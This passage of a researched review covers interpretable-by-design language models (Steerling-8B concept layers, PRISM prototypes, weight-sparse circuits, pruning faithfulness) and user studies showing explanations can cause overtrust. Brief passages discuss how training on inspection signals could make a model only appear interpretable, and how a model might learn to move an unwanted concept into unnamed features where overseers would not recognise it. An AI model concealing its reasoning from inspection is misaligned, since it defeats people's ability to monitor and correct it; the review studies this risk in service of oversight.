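These gaps come partly from mistakes that had little to do with concepts, so they don't measure how much interpretability itself lowers performance. Around the midpoint of pretraining, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall because the schedule was masking too many words. The corpus also contained little maths and code. A further stage of training on 150 billion tokens corrected both problems, raising MMLU from about 30% to 46% and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 14% to 44%. Isolating the effect of the concept layer would require training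 the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without it.

### How much the named concepts explain

Guide Labs' announcement reports that over 84% of each token's prediction comes from the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues give 87.6% for the later base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. They compute this share as

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|},$$

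using the contributions to the logit. This counts the unnamed concepts as explained. Suppose that in the goalkeeper example, 1.2 of the 1.5 remainder comes from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual. The share is then 94%, although the named concepts account for only 70%. It would also be 94% if the named concepts contributed 0.5 and the unnamed ones 4.2. The published figures therefore show that the residual is small, but not how much of a prediction a person could read.

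The concept names fit reasonably well. For a sample of concepts, a language-model judge rated how well each name matched the words that the concept promotes most, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs reports that the model also detects named concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, though this measures agreement with labels that another model produced.

In the scaling experiments, the concept layer improved with compute on every measure. Larger models kept the named and unnamed concepts more separate, while more training data mainly helped the concepts match their names. Instruction tuning raised the independence loss from 1.5 to 2.9, which suggests that the named and unnamed concepts overlap more in the version people would chat with.

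### Steering the text with concepts

Steering means pushing the model's activations towards or away from a concept while it generates text. The program adds the concept's direction to the activations at each masked position, starting several layers before the concept layer. It sets the strength so that the largest direct effect on any word's logit is the same for every concept. The altered activations then pass through the remaining layers of the backbone, so you can't predict the result from the simple sum.

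To suppress a concept, the program pushes in the opposite direction and also lowers the logits of words that the concept promotes. It leaves alone the words that the concept discourages, because subtracting the concept's contribution would raise their logits. Subtracting the contribution of "academic and commercial publishing", for example, made the unrelated word "breakpoints" more likely.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language-model judge scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2, and the harmonic mean combines the two scores so that a low value on either pulls it down:

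| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced worse text. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts didn't respond to steering at any strength. Further training included short phases in which the program injected concepts and the model learned to activate them and use words typical of them. Even then, steering did no better overall than a prompt had with the earlier version. Steering may still be useful for suppressing a subject, where a prompt is easy to override.

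In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs reports a test on harmful requests in which it suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers and copied the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model while it answered. The share of requests that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this worked better than fine-tuning a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples.

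The drop is large, but nearly a third of the requests still succeeded. Copying a refusal would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too, so a separate step would have to identify which requests to refuse. Guide Labs doesn't report a refusal rate for harmless requests.

### Whether the concepts only look meaningful

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make the model appear interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post compares this training to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. For example, the backbone could compute the next word in one set of directions and predict the passage's topics in another. The topic labels would then be accurate but have little to do with the choice of words.

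Placing the concepts on the path to the output does not guarantee that they affect it, because the residual can cancel whatever they add.

Experiments support the claim that the model predicts through its named concepts. Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the concept layer provides most of what the model needs. Steering with a named concept usually produces text about that concept. After pretraining, the words that concepts promote also matched their names, although no loss had directly linked a concept's direction to particular words. There would be no reason to expect this match if the labels did not reflect how the concepts affect the output.

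The strongest form of the objection, that the concepts have no effect, is therefore probably wrong. But the unnamed concepts could account for most of the model's accuracy, and the named ones could carry information their names don't describe, as they did in many image models. Deleting only the named part and measuring the loss of accuracy would test the first possibility. Rounding the named activations to yes or no would help test the second. It would also be useful to train a small model on shuffled concept labels and see which reported measures get worse.

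The present training also puts little pressure on the model to hide anything, because it rewards correct topic labels and doesn't punish unwanted topics. But Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to decide. A model trained that way might learn to move an unwanted concept into the unnamed part, where nobody would recognise it.

Even accurate concepts explain only the last step of a prediction, from concepts to words. If the model recommends the wrong dose of a drug and the explanation lists "cardiology" and "drug dosage", a doctor learns which concepts made the words more likely, but not how the 32 layers before the concept layer produced that dose.

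### Similar passages in the training data

Steerling-8B can also show training passages that resemble what it has written. The system averages the model's activations over a passage, and a small network converts the average into an embedding, which the system can compare with the embeddings of 11 billion training passages. A separate embedding model, related to the Atlas annotator, produced the training passages' embeddings, so the matches depend on how that model represents text as well as on how Steerling-8B does.

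In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the passage itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. Madsen and colleagues state that the search measures similarity and doesn't estimate whether a passage influenced the output.

Guide Labs is less careful in its post on harmful requests, where it describes tracing outputs "directly to their training sources". In one of the post's examples, the system returned a page about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president, for the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president". The page is on a related subject, but the model is very unlikely to have learned about Obama from it. Showing that a page influenced an output would require a retraining test.

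### PRISM and its learned prototypes

PRISM, a design by researchers at Harvard and Guide Labs, needs no concept labels. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapt the idea behind ProtoPNet, the image classifier that compares parts of a photo with stored examples. PRISM compares the backbone's final activation with thousands of learned prototypes, keeps those with the highest cosine similarities, and adds them up:

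$$\ell = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the similarity to prototype $p_i$, $r$ is the residual and $W$ is the output layer. Each prototype therefore favours a fixed set of next words. One prototype is most active after phrases such as "build a sense of" and favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". After training, a language model named it "psychological concepts". That name is somewhat imprecise for what looks like a pattern of phrasing, so it's better to check the favoured words and matching training passages than to rely on the name alone.

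Two losses keep the prototypes close to real text. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest activation in the current batch, and the other pulls each activation towards its nearest prototype. Ley and colleagues tested them on a 124-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. In one sentence, the top prototype for the word "cake" favoured "tiger" and "gorilla" without these losses, and "cake" and "pastry" with them. Adding the losses raised the model's overall loss only from 1.244 to 1.251.

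The prototypes also accounted for most of the prediction. Removing them raised the loss by about 8.1, compared with 0.64 for removing the residual, though an increase of 0.64 still matters relative to a loss of 1.25. Letting more prototypes be active at once reduces the residual's role, but it makes each prediction harder to interpret by spreading it over more parts.

Adding prototypes to a finished model worked less well than training the whole model with them from the start. The added prototypes carried 60–72% of the support for the correct word, compared with 94% for prototypes trained with the model. A developer who wants this kind of explanation should therefore plan for it before pretraining.

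At 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM has 1.7% more parameters than an ordinary language model and trains 2.7% more slowly. Its effect on accuracy depends on the training data. On one corpus, PRISM averaged 48.95% over seven benchmarks, compared with 48.89% for the ordinary model. On another, PRISM scored 47.32% and the ordinary model 49.67%, and PRISM needed 50 billion training tokens to match the accuracy the ordinary model had reached with 10 billion. Three smaller PRISM models scored 1.3 to 2.1 points below their ordinary counterparts.

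Prototypes also make data attribution faster. PRISM stores which prototypes each training token activated, so it can score the token's influence on an output without running the model on it again. On the small story model, this was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, the approximate influence method. Without the stored records, PRISM was only twice as fast. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but neither ranking is ground truth, and Ley and colleagues leave further retraining tests to future work.

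They also tried two kinds of editing on the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

- To reduce sexual content, they used a keyword filter to find 86 of the 16,384 prototypes and suppressed them. Over 50,000 pairs of texts, a language-model judge's average score for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and text quality stayed about the same.
- To improve answers, they fitted small corrections to the active prototypes, separately for each benchmark. Accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.3 for the same method using a sparse autoencoder. More than half of the total gain came from one test.

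The corrections are easy to inspect. For a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the original model chose "white light". The correction weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened others for electricity and heat, and the model then chose "heat". The corrections came from fitting to each benchmark, so they show that the prototypes contain useful information, but not that the original model used it well.

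### Prototypes inside the backbone

Steerling-8B and PRISM both leave the backbone as it is and make only its last step readable. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model gathers information from earlier text. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares every token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with a fixed set of learned prototypes, each acting as a channel that collects information from the context. Some channels keep information for longer than others. The computation needed for this step grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

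The prototypes receive no labels, but Yordanov and colleagues report that some come to represent concepts people can name, such as "woman". They also report that the design scales well with model and data size, is robust to small changes in its input, and performs well on text generation and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

If those channels are as readable as the examples suggest, they could show how information reaches the final prediction, which a concept layer at the end can't do. Yordanov and colleagues describe this only as a potential use. A channel that responds to "woman" may carry other information too, so its name needs the same tests as a concept in Steerling-8B.

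## Training transformers whose internal parts can be read

Some researchers try to make every layer of a transformer readable by limiting how many connections or neurons it can use. In the best examples so far, a person can trace a prediction from the input to the output through about a dozen parts. These examples come from small models doing simple tasks, and researchers disagree about whether the traced parts show how the full model works.

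### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so working out what activates each neuron is often not enough to read the network. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, but the model needs to represent three concepts. It can place them 120 degrees apart, with French at (1, 0), football at (−0.5, 0.87) and tax at (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer checks for a concept by multiplying the activation by that concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero. For a text about football alone, this gives 1 for football and 0 for the other two. For a text about football and tax, the activation is (−1, 0), and both concepts get only 0.5. The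 arrangement works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but neither number represents a single concept. The first, for example, is positive for French and negative for both football and tax.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with mostly readable neurons. To produce mixed neurons on purpose, they then trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of the model's layers. Each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the readable ones.

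Ordinary neurons may be more useful than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. That makes it easier to find the neurons behind a behaviour, but each neuron may still have several meanings.

### Keeping only the largest weights

An OpenAI team tried to discourage superposition during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero:

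1. Start with an ordinary transformer and update its weights in the usual way.
2. After each update, keep only the weights furthest from zero in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Tighten the limit gradually. The model starts with all its weights and reaches the final fraction about halfway through training. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000.
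4. At many points in the network, also keep only the largest quarter of the activations.

If a row of weights is (0.9, −0.05, −0.4, 0.02) and the limit is two nonzero weights, the row becomes (0.9, 0, −0.4, 0). The program still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if a later update makes it large enough.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading a concept across hundreds of neurons would use up connections that the model needs for other things, so training tends to give the concept a few parts of its own.

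The team trained the models on Python code that other OpenAI models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They also gave each model a full table of scores for which token tends to follow which. The table is easy to understand even though it isn't sparse, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

### Pruning the model to one task

Even a sparse model has far too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that are enough to perform one task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because adding to a set takes a different command from adding to a string.

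The parts of a circuit are very small. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the running total that passes through the network. An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, the program gives every node a switch. A node that is switched off stays frozen at its average activation over the pretraining data, whatever the input. The program then trains the switches, leaving the weights alone, to minimise

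$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes left on, and $c$ sets the price of each node. A switch has no slope to follow, since it is either on or off, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

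At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The team also switched off only each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model on. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the circuits contain parts of the full model that are necessary for those tasks.

Small circuits aren't always understandable, so the researchers also worked through three of them by hand, spending about a day on each.

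### The string-closing circuit

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates which kind of mark it was.

Then an attention head in layer 10 copies the type to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each position so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values at those positions. In this head, the detector supplies the key, the type supplies the value, and the query is effectively constant.

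Suppose the text so far is an opening double mark followed by two words. In invented numbers, the keys are 4, 0 and 0, the query is 1, and the values are 1, 0 and 0. The weight on the opening mark is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0 + e^0} \approx 0.96,$$

so the head's output is 0.96, which favours a closing double mark. If the opening mark were single, its value would be −1 and the output would be −0.96, which favours a single mark.

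The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the pretraining data, but others also respond to unrelated things. The diagram is therefore a nearly complete account of how the model closes strings in this task, but it doesn't cover everything these parts do.

### Bracket counting and a failure it predicted

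In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. The circuit marks every opening bracket, and an attention head then spreads its attention almost evenly over the text. Its output is therefore close to an average,

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $b_t$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A second head acts as a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if $d$ is high enough.

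An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray opening brackets | 4 | 15 | 0.27 | Two (wrong) |

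Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, then found them in the model. The failure on long lists occurred in the full, unpruned model, which makes it much stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss on the pruned task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, although other ways of counting could fail in the same way.

This circuit needed more tidying than the first. The researchers removed some parts that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They say it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. The same is probably true of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type by copying its name to the place where the code defines it, then using the name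 to look up the type later.

### Scale and cost

Making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its text predictions worse. Making it wider improves this trade-off. With the number of non-zero weights held fixed, a larger model predicted text better and had smaller circuits, because its connections could go in more places. But the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

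Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, while a sparse model's weights are scattered among zeros. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else. The current training method also leaves many neurons that never activate.

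Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They hope to produce a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 (2020) and to look for patterns that also occur in larger models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside of the method, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. A concept layer like Steerling-8B's takes far less compute, but it doesn't make individual weights readable.

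### Bridges to a dense model

The team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each attention module and each multilayer perceptron. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, in which one model does the first part of the computation and the other finishes it, for matching the dense model's predictions.

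A researcher can then pick a readable node in the sparse model and change the matching direction in the dense one:

$$\tilde{h} = h + s\,(a' - a)\,g.$$

Here $h$ is the dense model's activation, $a$ is the node's value on the current text, and $a'$ is its value on a contrasting text. The bridge supplies the direction $g$, and $s$ ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change).

In one test, the text contained a string opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the node for quotation mark type to the value it would have for a single mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a node that distinguishes lines ending in a colon from other lines, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

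These results are promising, but they come from two hand-picked nodes in four-layer models. They show that the dense model has a usable direction for each property, but not that it computes the property with the same circuit, because a bridge can translate between models that reach the same result in different ways. The team suggests training a bridged model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusals, which would take much less compute than explaining everything a large model does.

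### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model handles:

1. Set the weight to zero and record how much the model's predictions change at each position in a large body of text.
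2. Give a language model the passages where the predictions changed most, and have it write up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Test each rule by switching the weight on only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

The main measure is the share of the damage that a rule repairs:

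$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight on only where the rule applies, recovery is 90%. If the loss is 2.008 with the weight on everywhere else, recovery is 20%. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. This example meets the first two conditions. The third is needed because a rule that applied at every position would otherwise always pass.

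| Model | Rule passes on the text used to write it | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (children's stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (the same stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights in the multilayer perceptrons. The fairest comparison is between the two models Jacob Drori trained, because they learned from the same text. Comparisons with a model trained on Python are less fair because Python might be easier to describe with rules about tokens. Between Drori's two models, weights with a reliable rule were still about six times as common in the sparse one.

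The rules can also give more detail than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model seems to detect numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights show that separate weights deal with one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. The figures also vary with the language model that writes the rules, by up to about 30 percentage points in one comparison, although the four models always ranked in the same order. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, such as at the word "import", and not what the weight contributes there.

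### Whether a pruned circuit shows how the full model works

The main objection to the circuits is that pruning may create them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. In two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, which supports the OpenAI result. In the third task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found four signs that the circuits don't match the models they came from.

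After sentences such as "when leo went to the woods", a good model continues with "he" or "she" to match the name. Drori instead pruned a model to do a nonsensical task, continuing with "is" after male names and "when" after female names. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

Cancellation could explain this. Suppose one node adds 3 to the logit for "when" after a female name and another subtracts 3. These effects cancel in the full model, but switching off the second node creates a preference for "when". With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can find combinations that produce behaviour the full model doesn't have.

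In the real pronoun task, the full model's attention head attends strongly to the name. The pruned version of the same head attends equally to every word, and gets the right answer only because its remaining channels are close to zero on everything except names. The pruned circuit therefore leaves out an important part of what the head does.

Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

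Drori last tested how the circuits handle new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name, where "match the first name's gender" and "choose the opposite of the second name's gender" give the same answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

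One cause may be layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so layer normalisation enlarges those that remain, and a few weak nodes can have a strong effect. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale improved the circuits' behaviour on new inputs in one model but made it worse in another.

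These findings are a serious problem for pruning, but they don't all apply to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set unwanted nodes to zero, while OpenAI froze them at their averages, and Drori says that averages might have given more faithful circuits, at about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. OpenAI's reverse test would also reject the nonsense circuit, because the full model has no ability at that task to lose. It wouldn't necessarily reveal a node that has changed its role, since such a node can still be necessary. The bracket-counting circuit has the best support because it predicted mistakes that the full model went on to make. The single-weight test isn't affected, as it removes only one weight at a time and needs no pruning. (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe Drori's sparse model as having a dense output head, but Drori describes only bridges to a separate dense model.)

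Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. To meet it, a circuit must perform just as well after researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on another randomly chosen text, and swap the values of nodes that supposedly mean the same thing. A reply to Drori's post suggests another test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off. This would expose a circuit that works only because of a lucky combination of missing nodes.

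The problem extends beyond sparse models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the usual faithfulness scores ranked circuits in the wrong order. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a popular tool that replaces a model's layers with sparse features. In a small model with a known circuit, the tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps that gave the same answers.

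Anyone who prunes a model can run some inexpensive checks:

1. Prune several times from different random starting points and compare the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures how far two equally good circuits differ by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of edges in either.
2. Compare each node's activations in the pruned and full models on the same text.
3. Try inputs on which two plausible rules would give different answers, and check that the circuit agrees with the full model.
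4. Prune for a nonsense task and see how large the circuit is. A real circuit should be much smaller.

### Limiting neurons, experts or codes

A model can also have ordinary weights but use very few neurons at a time. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse transformer of this kind on children's stories. Each of its multilayer perceptrons has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight with the highest activations for each token. To measure how readable the neurons are, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width; guessing would give 50%.

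The cost in performance seems modest. Across 35 small models, the loss was close to

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of these layers relative to the rest of the model and $K$ is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss only as much as making the layers about 2.3 times wider lowers it. Nobody knows whether this holds for large models.

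The circuits were also small, with a median size of 12 neurons. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability that the model assigned to its answer. But each of these circuits explains only one prediction, while OpenAI's explain a whole task. Korznikov and colleagues also set the unused neurons to zero, so Drori's objection applies here.

Because the neurons are known, researchers can use the model to test other tools. An SAE trained on one layer's output found directions whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

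A survey by a separate group, Gao, Meng and colleagues, covers several other designs. Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Developers usually spread tokens evenly across the experts, so an expert need not have a recognisable subject. Interpretable versions use many more experts and make each one much smaller. One example is the Mixture of Decoders, which *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity* (Chrysos, 2026) describes as splitting a dense layer into thousands of specialised sublayers.

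| Design | What a person can read | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Which experts handled a token | Chrysos reports that the Mixture of Decoders preserves performance better than alternatives, in models of up to 3 billion parameters | Some experts may get too much work and others almost none |
| Codebook features | Which few entries from a learned list replaced an activation | Often recognisable features, learned without labels | Tests cover only fairly small models and few tasks |
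| Backpack models | Which fixed "sense" of each word contributed to the next word | Editing a sense changes particular behaviours without disturbing much else | Adding up fixed senses may miss meanings that depend on how words combine |

The Mixture of Decoders has been tried at a much larger scale than weight-sparse training, but its explanations are coarser. If an expert handles only legal text, a reader can learn from its label what kind of text the model recognised, but the calculation inside the expert can be as hard to follow as in any other network.

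## Testing whether people understand and decide better

An explanation can describe a model exactly and still be of no use to the person reading it. Researchers test for three kinds of benefit, which people often confuse:

- Predicting the model: given a new case, can the person say what the model will output?
- Catching its mistakes: does the person notice when the output is wrong?
- Deciding better: are the person's final decisions more accurate than they would be without the explanation?

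*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird photos, scores people's ability to name the bird separately from their ability to predict the model's mistakes, because someone can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the main design, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked.

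The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

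The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for how unusual that combination is, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and seeing the weights made the estimates even worse. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, gave similar results.

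### Finding faults in the data

Even data scientists can miss problems when they use these tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset on people's incomes, a trained model and a tool for inspecting it. Six used an additive model, and five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The researchers asked questions that pointed towards six problems, and participants found 2.5 of them on average.

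The two problems that most people noticed weren't faults in the data. Ten people doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The faults in the data were harder to find:

| Fault in the data | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
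| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

Participants made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as one. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

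Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those with the additive model read the charts more accurately than those with SHAP. This result favours a design that one of the researchers, Caruana, helped to develop. Fewer than 6% of those using either tool could accurately say what the score on any of the charts meant. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. They found the model less reasonable but rated it just as ready to deploy.

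Neither part of the study had a group without a tool, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. It still comes closest of these experiments to testing data inspection. The evaluations of OLMoTrace, SAE comparisons and predictive data debugging measured what the tools produced, and in the study of Atlas concept names, people answered questions only about the names. None of them tested whether someone with the tool finds more faults than someone without it.

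### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four kinds of explanation for image classifiers on 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 each. In one task, people saw a prediction about a bird photo with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct species, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

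| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc heat map) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (adds up evidence from small regions) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (decision tree of prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones by about 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet, the largest gap, and by about 3 with ProtoTree, the smallest. When the model was wrong, people chose the right species only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar two image parts looked barely correlated with the model's scores (0.06).

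Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it in low-risk uses, and 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

*HIVE* compares people's performance with chance, not with that of a group that saw no explanation. So it shows that these explanations often fail to expose mistakes, but not that they caused people to believe the predictions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a rival test, objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores and divided the prototypes by species, unlike the models themselves. Some simplification was hard to avoid because the full ProtoTree has 511 decision points and pilot participants found it overwhelming.

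### How explanations cause overtrust

Studies with a control group give better evidence about cause. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items with various kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together cut the odds of a correct label by about half compared with no help. Showing the verdict alone did not reduce the odds by a statistically significant amount. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect.

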